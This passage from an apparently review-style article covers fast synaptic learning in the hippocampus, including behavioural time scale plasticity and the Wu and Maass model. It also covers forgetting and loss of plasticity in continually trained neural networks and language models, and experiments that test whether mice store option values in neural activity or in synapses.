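As a mouse runs along a track, these CA3 neurons fire one after another, while a CA1 neuron stays silent. Then input from the entorhinal cortex, another nearby region, triggers a plateau potential, a large calcium-driven voltage change in the CA1 neuron's dendrites that lasts a few tenths of a second. The neuron's weak synapses that were active in the seconds before or after the plateau become stronger. On later laps, the neuron fires around the place where the plateau occurred, usually beginning a little before the mouse gets there. This change is called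 behavioural time scale plasticity (BTSP), and a single plateau can be enough to produce it.

The width of the new place field reflects the length of the window, because a mouse that runs faster covers more ground in a few seconds and ends up with a wider field. In hippocampal slices, pairing weak input with a plateau five times roughly tripled synaptic strength when the two coincided. The effect was smaller when the input came more than three seconds before the plateau. Jain, Nakahata and colleagues (2024), in *Dendritic, delayed, stochastic CaMKII activation in behavioural time scale plasticity*, produced this strengthening in a single spine. CaMKII, an enzyme that stays active after the calcium signal that switches it on, seems to be part of the mechanism. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, found that this plasticity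 was severely impaired in mice with a mutation that speeds up the enzyme's signalling.

BTSP can also move an existing place field. In *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021) triggered plateaus at chosen spots while mice ran on a circular treadmill. Over a few laps, most of the place fields shifted toward the chosen spot. Synapses active near the plateau had strengthened, and those responsible for the old field had weakened.

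Whether a synapse strengthens or weakens seems to depend on its current weight rather than on how much the neuron was firing in its old field. The team made eight silent neurons fire about five times a second during training, and no synapses weakened. They also almost completely suppressed firing in the old fields of five place cells, and the synapses there weakened anyway. However, an electrode in the cell body controls the voltage in distant dendrites only imperfectly, and very strong suppression did reduce the strengthening.

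Milstein and colleagues' model treats the change as a contest between strengthening and weakening. If each plateau counts as one step and the maximum weight is 1, it reduces to

ΔW = (1 − W)P − WD,

where P and D are the sizes of the strengthening and weakening processes. Both depend on how much the synapse's eligibility trace overlaps with the signal from the plateau. Unlike the trace in a standard three-factor rule, this one requires only input activity. Weakening starts at a lower overlap than strengthening, so it dominates when the input and the plateau are several seconds apart. The table uses illustrative values, P = 0.6 and D = 0.2 for inputs close to the plateau and P = 0.05 and D = 0.2 for inputs several seconds away.

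| Input's timing | Starting weight | Weight after one plateau | Weight after many plateaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the plateau | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Close to the plateau | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Several seconds away | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Several seconds away | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

Rearranging the formula gives ΔW = (P + D)(W* − W), where W* = P/(P + D) is the weight in the last column. This again has the form of the Q update, with a learning rate of 0.8 for inputs close to the plateau. One event removes 80% of the difference between a weak synapse and a strong one, which erases most of what the old weights stored.

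### Storing thousands of memories quickly

Such a high learning rate should cause rapid forgetting. Wu and Maass (2025), in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity*, showed how a network could largely avoid this. The model's synapses have only two strengths, 0 and 1. If an input is active between 6 seconds before and 4 seconds after the start of a plateau, its synapse flips with probability one half.

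The network has 25,000 inputs, representing CA3, and 39,000 memory neurons, representing CA1, about a tenth of the numbers in a rat. Each remembered item activates 0.5% of the inputs, or about 125. Plateaus occur in a random 0.5% of the memory neurons, or about 195. The percentage for plateaus comes from recordings in which a CA1 neuron had a plateau about once every 2,000 seconds. Each plateau opens a ten-second window, so a neuron has a 0.5% chance of being in one at any given moment.

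Wu and Maass presented 30,000 items once each to a network that learns by BTSP. Afterwards, a cue missing a third of an item's active inputs still activated a set of memory neurons similar to the set for the complete item. A network with fixed random connections tolerated hardly any missing inputs. A Hopfield network, the standard model of associative memory, performed about as well as the BTSP network, but it needs weights with many distinguishable values, and it took 100 steps to produce an answer where the BTSP network took one.

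The network also retained old items. With added feedback connections, it could fill in the missing part of a cue, and after 10,000 items it did this almost as accurately for the first hundred as for the last hundred. Old items last because each later item changes very few synapses. A given synapse changes only if the item activates its input (1 chance in 200), the receiving neuron has a plateau (1 in 200) and the synapse then flips (1 in 2). That is 1 chance in 80,000 per item, so about 88% of synapses remain unchanged after 10,000 further items. If each item involved 10% of the inputs and 10% of the neurons instead, half of the synapses would have changed after about 140 items.

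The model also separates similar memories, which would help an animal when the rules of a place change but its surroundings look much the same. If a neuron has a plateau during each of two similar items, many of the synapses activated by both items switch on and then off again, and the neuron drops out of both memories. The sets of neurons that still represent the two items then overlap less than the sets for unrelated items. But this separation requires fairly frequent plateaus, and Wu and Maass demonstrated it with a plateau probability of 2%. Recall from partial cues was already worse at 1% than at 0.5%.

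In a real animal, plateaus may not be as rare or as random as in the model. *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1* (2025) reports that when experimenters moved a reward, the plateau rate rose from 0.003 to 0.15 per 100 spikes. Such a burst of plasticity would help the animal learn the new location but would also put more old memories at risk. Wu and Maass tested recall with plasticity switched off, which a brain cannot do.

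### How far the finding extends

BTSP seems to be common when animals learn naturally. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* (2022) found that silent neurons acquired place fields in a single lap, with the features expected of BTSP. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (2026) found that similar events create responses to smells, and the experimenters also induced them artificially in single neurons.

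Place fields can also form without BTSP. Sumegi, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse calcium dynamics underlie place field formation in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells*, imaged mice running through a virtual corridor. After setting aside ambiguous cases, they classed 311 new place fields as BTSP-like and 58 as formed in some other way. Many large calcium signals produced no place field, so a strong burst of activity is not enough to form one. Some place fields may need no new plasticity. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* (2025) notes that place fields appear in new environments even when drugs block NMDA receptors, which suggests that existing connections can already be strong enough to produce them.

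Fast learning also occurs outside the hippocampus, through a different mechanism. In *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning* (Piette, Hubert and colleagues, 2026), mice touched a piece of sticky tape once. A day later, 63% avoided a new piece, and other groups still avoided it after a month. A contact of less than five seconds was enough for most mice. Synapses from the cortex to the striatum, a region that helps select actions, strengthened after short contacts, and interfering with the cannabinoid signalling behind this change impaired the learning. Mice could also learn from longer contacts without this strengthening, so they probably have more than one way to learn this avoidance.

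These results contradict the assumption that weight change must be slow. It is less clear whether animals use such changes to choose between options in a reversal task. When a place field moves overnight or within a lap, the brain represents a location differently, but the animal still has to decide what to do there. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (2026) lists whether BTSP operates outside CA1, including in the neocortex, as an open question. In *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026) found that irregular firing can widen the STDP window to behavioural timescales, so Hebbian plasticity might also link events further apart in time than the classic experiments suggest.

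### Protecting old memories

Rare plateaus and sparse activity limit overwriting by restricting which synapses change. Varying how easily each synapse changes could also limit it. Metaplasticity is the regulation of plasticity itself, usually by a synapse's earlier activity. Suppose that a synapse with two possible strengths flips with probability 0.1 at each conflicting event. After 50 such events, only 0.5% of these synapses have never flipped. If repeated confirmation has lowered the probability to 0.001, 95% have never flipped. But when the world really has changed, it takes about 690 events for half of these less plastic synapses to flip. Iigaya's model addresses this by using surprise to make the synapses plastic again.

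Experiments show that synapses do have metaplasticity. Abraham and colleagues report that the same stimulation can cause LTP or LTD depending on the synapses' earlier activity. In one study they summarise, activating a class of glutamate receptors beforehand made later LTP last longer. But results like these describe how synapses respond to stimulation, and don't establish whether an animal uses metaplasticity to protect a particular memory while it learns something new, as the models assume.

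According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores each experience quickly, while the neocortex learns slowly from many experiences. During sleep and quiet waking, hippocampal neurons repeat the firing sequences of earlier experiences, at a faster pace in sleep. The theory holds that this replay lets the cortex gradually integrate new information with what it has already learned.

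A small example shows why mixing old and new examples in training matters. A unit predicts whether a bird can fly by adding two weights, one for having wings and one for singing. Both start at 0.5, so a robin, which has wings and sings, correctly scores 1. A penguin has wings but does not sing, so it scores 0.5 when it should score 0. Training on penguins alone pushes the wings weight to 0, and the robin's score falls to 0.5. Alternating between penguins and robins leads to a weight of 0 for wings and 1 for singing, which is right for both birds.

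Several observations support the theory. People who have lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain can hardly form new memories of events but keep many old ones, and rats learn a maze more slowly if experimenters disrupt the bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany replay. *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* (2026) argues that regions with sparser activity can tolerate more plastic synapses. This also fits the theory, since the hippocampus has very sparse activity and a rapid turnover of spines, whereas activity in the neocortex seems to be less sparse.

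The division of labour is probably less strict than the simplest version of the theory suggests. Piette and colleagues' mice used synapses in the striatum to form a month-long memory from one brief contact, so fast storage also happens outside the hippocampus. A review that Abraham and colleagues summarise proposes that the hippocampus's role depends on how unfamiliar the new information is, and that familiar material updates existing knowledge. Experiments that disrupt replay show that replay helps learning, but not that it moves a memory into the cortex. Within the hippocampus, *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus* (2025) found that BTSP rebuilt place fields every day, and that cells that kept their fields for longer had more plateaus, 5.4 per session against 3.6. Some lasting memories may therefore depend on repeated relearning rather than on being stored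 unchanged.

### Local rules and backpropagation

Deep networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how much each unit contributed to the error. Gerstner and colleagues point out that a brain would need a well-tuned feedback circuit to deliver a separate error signal to each neuron. A three-factor rule needs only information at the synapse and one broadcast signal, so the weight can change as soon as that signal arrives. But the signal is the same for the synapse that caused a success and for others that happened to be active at the same time. A local rule may therefore need more trials on a task that requires coordinated changes across several layers, even though each update is quick. Feedback through fixed random connections is one intermediate possibility, and it can support learning similar to backpropagation.

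New memories can still interfere with old ones when the learning rule is local. Wu and Maass compare BTSP with an earlier one-shot rule that was also local but depended on the receiving neuron's firing. Under the earlier rule, new items kept recruiting the same neurons, and older memories degraded markedly. The BTSP network does better because it spreads its changes at random over a large population of neurons and alters few synapses each time. An engineer could try the same approach in a network trained by backpropagation.

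## How do machines keep learning by changing weights, and what goes wrong?

Unlike Wu and Maass's network, gradient descent usually changes nearly every weight at every step, and it computes each change from the current data alone. A network that trains on one task after another can therefore develop two separate problems. Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills, can begin during the first new task. Loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn anything new, often appears only after very long training. Experimenters detect forgetting by retesting the network on old examples. They detect loss of plasticity by checking whether the network learns new tasks as well as it once did, or as well as a fresh network does.

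### Why new data damages old skills

The gradient of a task's error lists how fast the error rises as each weight increases. A training step moves the weights against the gradient of the new task, by a small step size η. The effect on the old task is approximately

change in old error ≈ −η (g_old · g_new),

where g_old and g_new are the gradients of the two tasks, and the dot product multiplies them weight by weight and adds up the results. If the product is positive, the step helps both tasks. If it is negative, the old error rises. Ordinary training never computes g_old, so nothing prevents this.

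The unit that predicts whether a bird can fly gives a small example. Its weights for wings and for singing both start at 0.5. If one step of training on penguins lowers the wings weight to 0.4, the robin's score falls from 1, which was correct, to 0.9. With the error defined as half the squared difference between the score and the right answer, the penguin's gradient is now (0.4, 0) and the robin's is (−0.1, −0.1). Their dot product is −0.04, so the next step on penguins will make the robin's score worse again.

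*Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) describes gradient episodic memory, a 2017 method that stores some old examples so that it can compute g_old. When the new gradient conflicts with g_old, the method replaces it with the nearest gradient that doesn't, which here is (0.2, −0.2). The corrected step lowers the wings weight and raises the singing weight by the same amount, so the penguin's score falls and the robin's stays at 0.9.

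Forgetting is avoidable here because some pair of weights is right for both birds. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about large networks. A network with enough spare capacity could learn new data without changing its outputs on old data, but only if the training objective includes something that represents the old data.

Durstewitz and colleagues sort the remedies into four groups: penalties for changing the weights, separate or frozen modules, replay of old data, and partial resets of the network. Resets mainly address loss of plasticity, and the other three mainly address forgetting.

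### Penalties on important weights

The standard penalty method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced. Its designers took the idea from brains, in which synapses that matter for an old skill become less plastic. After the network has learned task A, training on task B minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)².

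Here L_B is the error on the new task, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is its value at the end of task A. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the network's predictions on task A depend on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most for task A.

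With a single weight, the spring penalty can only trade performance on one task for performance on the other. Suppose the old task is best at θ = 0 and the new one at θ = 1, and the new task's error is ½(θ − 1)². With a penalty strength λF of 9, the total is ½(θ − 1)² + (9/2)θ², which is smallest at θ = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The old skill survives, but the new task's error falls only from 0.5 to 0.405. With a strength of 1, the weight settles at 0.5, halfway between the two tasks' best values.

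Now suppose the network has a second weight that the old task hardly uses, with a penalty strength of 0.1, and the new task only requires the two weights to add up to 1. The best solution is then 0.01 for the first weight and 0.90 for the second. The network learns most of the new task and barely moves the weight that the old task depends on. EWC therefore works well as long as some weights remain free, but each further task is likely to leave fewer of them.

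The original derivation of EWC covers only two tasks, and *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes doubts about extending it to more. Later results give some reason for those doubts. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) trained a model on four vision-and-language tasks in sequence. With plain EWC, the model ended up losing 90.66% of what it had gained on the second task. With a revised version, it lost 27.48% and learned the new tasks about as well. Researchers still use EWC as a baseline for new methods, but it no longer counts as a method that prevents forgetting well on its own.

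### Replay of old data

Replay trains the network on old examples together with new ones, so every update includes the gradient from the old examples. Durstewitz and colleagues trace the idea to replay in the hippocampus. The method requires access to the old data, which is a practical difficulty because the training text of most language models is private or enormous.

A language model can generate examples of old tasks to use in place of stored ones. Marek and colleagues trained a small model on addition, then digit reversal, sorting and a second kind of addition. With standard training, each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. In the replay version, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate practice problems for the old tasks. Training on these problems alongside the new task eliminated the forgetting without any stored examples.

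The same approach worked on Llama 3.2, an existing chat model with a billion parameters, which the team trained to write code in a hardware description language. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model produced passages resembling its original training data. The team then penalised any change in its predictions on those passages, which almost eliminated forgetting. When the passages came from another model's training data instead, penalising changed predictions still worked, but training Llama to predict the passages increased forgetting, possibly because the model had to learn a new distribution.

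Replay cannot increase how much a model can store. Transformers store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. After Marek and colleagues saturated such a model by training it on 100 billion tokens of text, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish while losing little of its English.

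In speech recognition, replay and EWC seem to complement each other. *Navigating the Reality Gap* (2025) adapted a recogniser to clinical telephone calls. With EWC alone, the recogniser's word error rate on an earlier benchmark rose by 4.76 points, more than with replay alone. Combining the two limited the rise to 2.55 points, the smallest in the study, and the error rate on the calls was only 0.11 points higher than with EWC alone.

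### Separate and frozen modules

One way to keep further training from damaging a network's old weights is to freeze them and train only new ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models, freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the network uses W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, B might be 1,000 by 8 and A 8 by 1,000, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Because W never changes, removing BA restores the old network exactly.

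However, the network behaves as before only while the addition is switched off. If the same addition stays on for every input, it also changes the outputs for old tasks. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. Giving each task its own module solves this, but only if the system gets a cue for which module to use, and a mouse in a reversal task gets no such cue.

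Models that learn through add-on modules can still need replay. *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models* (2026) trained small add-on modules for one language after another. On the sequence English, French, Spanish, adding replay raised the score from 62.3 to 89.6. On English, Hindi, Bengali, the score was 91.3 without replay, and adding it brought almost no improvement.

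### Resetting little-used units

A network can lose its ability to learn even if it has forgotten nothing. This can happen when its units output zero whenever their total input is negative. If training changes a unit's weights so that its total input is negative for every example, its output is always zero, and so is the gradient for its incoming weights. Gradient descent then can't adjust those weights to make the unit active again.

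Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of the problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They turned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks in which a network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. For each pair, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and was tested on 200 others. All the tasks were about equally hard, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks. The study's preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

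In a second experiment, the team gave a larger network 5 classes of images, then 10, and so on up to 100. The network kept training on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, but by the end it was 5% less accurate. In a third experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Even when the ground's friction stayed constant, the ant's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed.

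Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small step to ordinary training. For each hidden unit, the program keeps a running measure of usefulness,

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|,

where h is the unit's activity and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. Every so often, the program resets the least useful unit. The unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become zero so that the reset does not disturb the network's output. New units start with no measured usefulness, so the program protects them from another reset for a set number of updates. In the 100-class experiment, a layer of 512 units had a replacement rate of 0.00001 per step, which works out at one reset every 200 updates or so. That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity.

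### What later work changed

The 2024 study concluded that lasting plasticity requires a continual source of randomness, but its own results only partly support this. L2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and adds no randomness, also maintained plasticity on the ImageNet tasks, though continual backpropagation did better. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) reported that scaling down the weights restored plasticity in image classifiers without resets. Later work also supports the reset method. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), a network trained by ordinary gradient descent got steadily worse, and switching to continual backpropagation halfway through reversed the trend.

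Small weights may help for several reasons. *SingularClip* (2026) describes one that applies to networks with normalisation layers, which rescale activity to a standard range. In the affected parts of such a network, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. Each step of plain gradient descent is then a quarter as big relative to the weights, so at a fixed learning rate, learning slows as the weights grow.

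Nobody has found a single cause of plasticity loss. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) found that the link between large weights and poor plasticity reversed from one benchmark to another. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026), the proposed mechanism could not explain why networks with batch normalisation lost plasticity. An engineer who monitors only the number of inactive units, or only the size of the weights, could therefore miss a loss of plasticity.

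How abruptly tasks change also matters. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) repeatedly had a network memorise random labels for images of digits, with a new set of labels each time. With abrupt changes, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When each set of labels blended into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed close to perfect. Benchmarks with abrupt switches may therefore exaggerate the problem for environments that change gradually. Resetting inactive units helped less on their text tasks than on images.

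For language models, the most informative study so far is by Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. At intervals they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. The two smallest models started to get worse right after the first rotation. Larger ones improved for a while before they, too, got worse. The decline began later in larger models, roughly after

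T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters outside the embedding table. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a start at 1.8 trillion tokens, or 1,800 per parameter. Developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, according to Marek and colleagues, so the problem could already affect models in use. But that prediction extrapolates well beyond the sizes tested, and the measured effect was small enough for differences between languages to obscure it. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so a changing environment is not necessary.

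### Forgetting in language models

Developers usually adapt a finished language model in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, often written by people or by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives its results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. "Drop" is the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement.

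| New task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, which are answers the current model has just produced. Reinforcement learning mostly adjusts the probabilities of answers the model might already have given. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the original model had little effect in most cases. Supervised fine-tuning also caused far less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers for itself at the start of each pass through the data.

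In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed the more general rule that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from its original ones, however it was trained. They measured this distance by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, a network was shown a digit and had to answer with any digit of the same parity (odd or even), so each image had several correct labels. When the team chose the correct labels that required the least change, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that the rule did not always hold in their experiments.

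Training a model on correct answers can still damage it if their style differs from the model's own. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this mathematically for a simple classifier, where fitting the style of the examples shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) challenged the whole comparison by repeating the general-knowledge experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, where fine-tuning had done the most damage. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning matched the gain from reinforcement learning and caused essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task with another model, similar changes lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on old ones. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and found that it limited the gain, but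 they trained the model on answers it had written before training began. Smaller batches may explain part of the disagreement, since they allow more updates in each pass through the data.

The 38.5-point drop therefore seems to result mostly from aggressive settings that developers can avoid, but on-policy training still has some advantage. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with an on-policy method that also learns from example answers. With a drop of at most 3 points allowed elsewhere, the on-policy method gained 18.5 points on bar exam questions and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3. The on-policy method also worked across a wider range of learning rates, though it too caused severe forgetting at high ones.

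Some of this forgetting may be a failure to use knowledge the model still has. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, performance fell mostly on tasks that require writing an answer, such as code and mathematics, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite suggests that a little retraining can restore lost abilities. All these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems.

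### How the benchmarks differ from animal tasks

Many continual-learning tests signal when the task changes, whereas a mouse has to infer a reversal from missing rewards. In task-incremental learning, the network even receives a label for the current task. In the ImageNet experiment, Dohare and colleagues reset the output layer at every switch, which they acknowledge gives the network information it should not have. Some remedies also need to be given the timing of task changes. EWC needs it to record the old weights and their importance when a task ends, and Marek and colleagues' replay method needs it to freeze a copy at the right time.

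The feedback also differs. A labelled image gives the network the right answer whatever it guessed, whereas an animal learns only the outcome of its own choice and so has to explore. Most benchmarks don't test exploration. They also tend to count every lost skill as a failure, although forgetting can be useful when old conditions never return.

The largest difference is the amount of experience. The ImageNet network saw 300,000 image presentations for each pair of classes, and the simulated ant had 2 million steps between changes in friction. Hattori and colleagues' mice had 60 to 80 trials before the reward chances changed again. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, observe that deep reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly where an agent can practise extensively and the environment hardly changes. Their example is an agent that trained in simulation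 and then beat champion players of a racing game with its policy fixed. Durstewitz and colleagues point out that most remedies for forgetting still rely on gradient descent, so even a network that keeps all its old skills usually needs many examples to learn the next one.

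## How can an experiment show which route a brain is using?

An animal can make the same choices whether it stores a value in neural activity or in synapses, so an experimenter has to interfere with one of the two stores and see how behaviour changes. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues used their two circuit models of foraging to work out which kinds of interference would affect the models' behaviour differently.

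### Two ways to hold a value

Both models simulate a mouse that licks left or right for water, waits several seconds and chooses again. A valuation network holds one value for each option and passes both values to an action selection network, where the options compete until one is selected.

In the activity model, the valuation network receives the reward prediction error as a 100-millisecond input after each choice. This input moves the network's activity to a new position along the line attractor for the chosen option, and the activity stays there until the next outcome.

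In the synaptic model, each option has a population of neurons that excite one another through synapses of strength w. Leaving out the weak inhibition between the two populations, the activity r of one population follows

τ dr/dt = −r + wr + I,

where I is a constant background input and τ is 10 milliseconds. The activity settles at r = I/(1 − w). With I = 0.1, it settles at 0.2 if w is 0.5 and at 0.8 if w is 0.875. Rewards change w, and the resting activity follows.

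In both models, the neurons fire at a steady, value-dependent rate throughout the wait. Researchers have recorded such firing in the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex of mice. Because the synaptic model also produces it, this firing does not by itself show that the memory is held in neural activity.

### Disturbing a value during the wait

Suppose the left option has a value of 0.8 and a pulse of light, acting on light-sensitive proteins in the neurons, lowers the activity to 0.5. In the synaptic model, the pulse does not change w, so the activity climbs back towards 0.8 with a time constant of τ/(1 − w), which is 80 milliseconds here. After half a second, less than 1% of the disturbance remains. In the activity model, the activity stays at 0.5, and the animal should choose as if it had recently missed several rewards (four or five in a row, for a value learner with a learning rate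 of 0.1).

The light has to be timed so that it doesn't disturb activity during the reward. In both models, the prediction error depends on current activity, so a disturbance that overlaps with the reward would change what the synapses learn and could leave a lasting effect in the synaptic model as well.

The pattern of stimulation matters too, because a line attractor is only sensitive to pushes along the line. In the simulations, a random or uniform push had to be about three to five times as strong as a push along the value direction to have a comparable effect. Ordinary light stimulation resembles a uniform push. But stimulating only the 10% of neurons that encoded an option's value most strongly changed the encoded value by 83%. The lack of a lasting trace after a weak, uniform pulse is therefore poor evidence against the activity model.

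Kim and colleagues applied this logic to their trained recurrent networks. They pushed the activity along the direction that tracks the probability of a reversal, which biased the networks' choices, and used pushes in a random direction as a control. Nobody can yet push activity in a real brain this precisely, because the experimenter would have to identify the relevant neurons and stimulate each one by the right amount.

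### Reward signals, timescales and altered connections

The two models also need different reward signals. In the activity model, the prediction error moves the value directly, so it must reach only the line for the chosen option. In the synaptic model, the same signal can go to every neuron, because feedback from the action selection network briefly raises the activity of the chosen population and only synapses between strongly active neurons change. Blocking that feedback should therefore stop learning in the synaptic model. The activity model was designed without it, because strong feedback would corrupt the stored values.

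A purely global prediction error would count against the activity model, but an action-specific one would be compatible with both that model and weight change, because it could also control plasticity. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues knew of no evidence for the dopamine signals the activity model requires. *Lateralized nigrostriatal dopamine pathway activation promotes early reversal learning* has since reported some specificity. After mice had learned to turn left in a maze for food, the experimenters moved the food to the right. Inhibiting dopamine neurons on one side of the brain reduced turns towards the opposite side, but only during the first reversal within a session. Afterwards the mice learned as well as controls despite the inhibition. The dopamine signal in this task was at least partly tied to the side of the action, but this is far from showing that it points along a value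 axis.

The two models also differ in how long small random fluctuations in activity should last. In the synaptic model, the value is I/(1 − w) and the time constant is τ/(1 − w), so they rise and fall together. With the numbers above, fluctuations fade with a time constant of 20 milliseconds when the value is 0.2 and 80 milliseconds when it is 0.8. In the activity model, the connections never change, so the time constant should be the same at every value. An experimenter could test this by recording activity, without perturbing it.

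Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues cite a 2016 monkey study by Cavanagh and colleagues as consistent with the synaptic prediction. Judging by its title, *Autocorrelation structure at rest predicts value correlates of single neurons during reward-guided choice*, that study relates differences between neurons at rest to how they encode value. The model makes the stricter prediction that the timescale of the same neurons changes from trial to trial as the value changes.

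Finally, the models differ in how well they tolerate changes in their connections. A small error in the activity model's weights makes its values drift, and the risk grows with the number of values. If each value had a 10% chance of drifting badly, a network with ten values would have a 65% chance that at least one did. Random input noise also makes the values wander, so they should become less accurate during long waits. In the synaptic model, random changes in the synapses of 200 neurons per population mostly cancel out, so the average activity stays intact.

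The synaptic model is less robust to a change that affects all its synapses in the same way. If every synapse became 1% stronger, w would rise from 0.875 to about 0.884 and the value from 0.80 to 0.86. This error would not grow during the wait, however, and later rewards would correct it.

Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues favour the synaptic model mainly because it is more robust and doesn't need an elaborate reward signal. They add that it adapts more easily to tasks in which one option improves whenever the other gets worse. In the synaptic model, stronger inhibition between the two populations is enough to make one value fall as the other rises, whereas the activity model needs a new alignment between its reward signal and its value axes.

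These arguments are about plausibility, and they apply to the particular circuits the team built. The activity model is nearly linear, and the team acknowledges that strong nonlinearities, or a chain of separate stable states instead of a continuous line, could make it more robust. Koulakov and colleagues' model of the eye-movement circuit uses such a chain. Deciding between the two stores therefore requires experiments in animals.

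### Blocking plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex

To test whether mice use meta-reinforcement learning, Hattori and colleagues interfered with plasticity and activity separately in the same region.

In their reversal task, a computer decided on every trial whether to load each of two ports with water. The chances were 60% for one port and 10% for the other, or 52.5% and 17.5%. A loaded port kept its water until the mouse licked there, a rule called baiting. After eight trials in a row at the 60% port, the other port has a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of holding water, so an occasional visit there is worthwhile. The team also trained five recurrent networks on the task, which learned to exploit baiting by alternating between ports. The mice mainly learned to favour the side that had recently given more water. To measure the strength of this preference, the team predicted each choice from the rewards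 and choices of the previous five trials.

To block plasticity, the team used a virus to make neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex produce a light-activated inhibitor of CaMKII, an enzyme that also seems to take part in BTSP. The inhibitor prevents new long-term potentiation but leaves existing potentiation in place. An implanted optical fibre delivered light for three seconds after every choice, through 30 training sessions. Five mice had the inhibitor. Five control mice from the same litters received the same light, but the virus gave their neurons only a fluorescent protein. The trainer did not know which mice had the inhibitor.

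The groups performed similarly for the first five days. After that, the mice with blocked plasticity chose the better side less often, relied less on reward history and changed their strategy more between sessions. The block delayed learning but did not prevent it.

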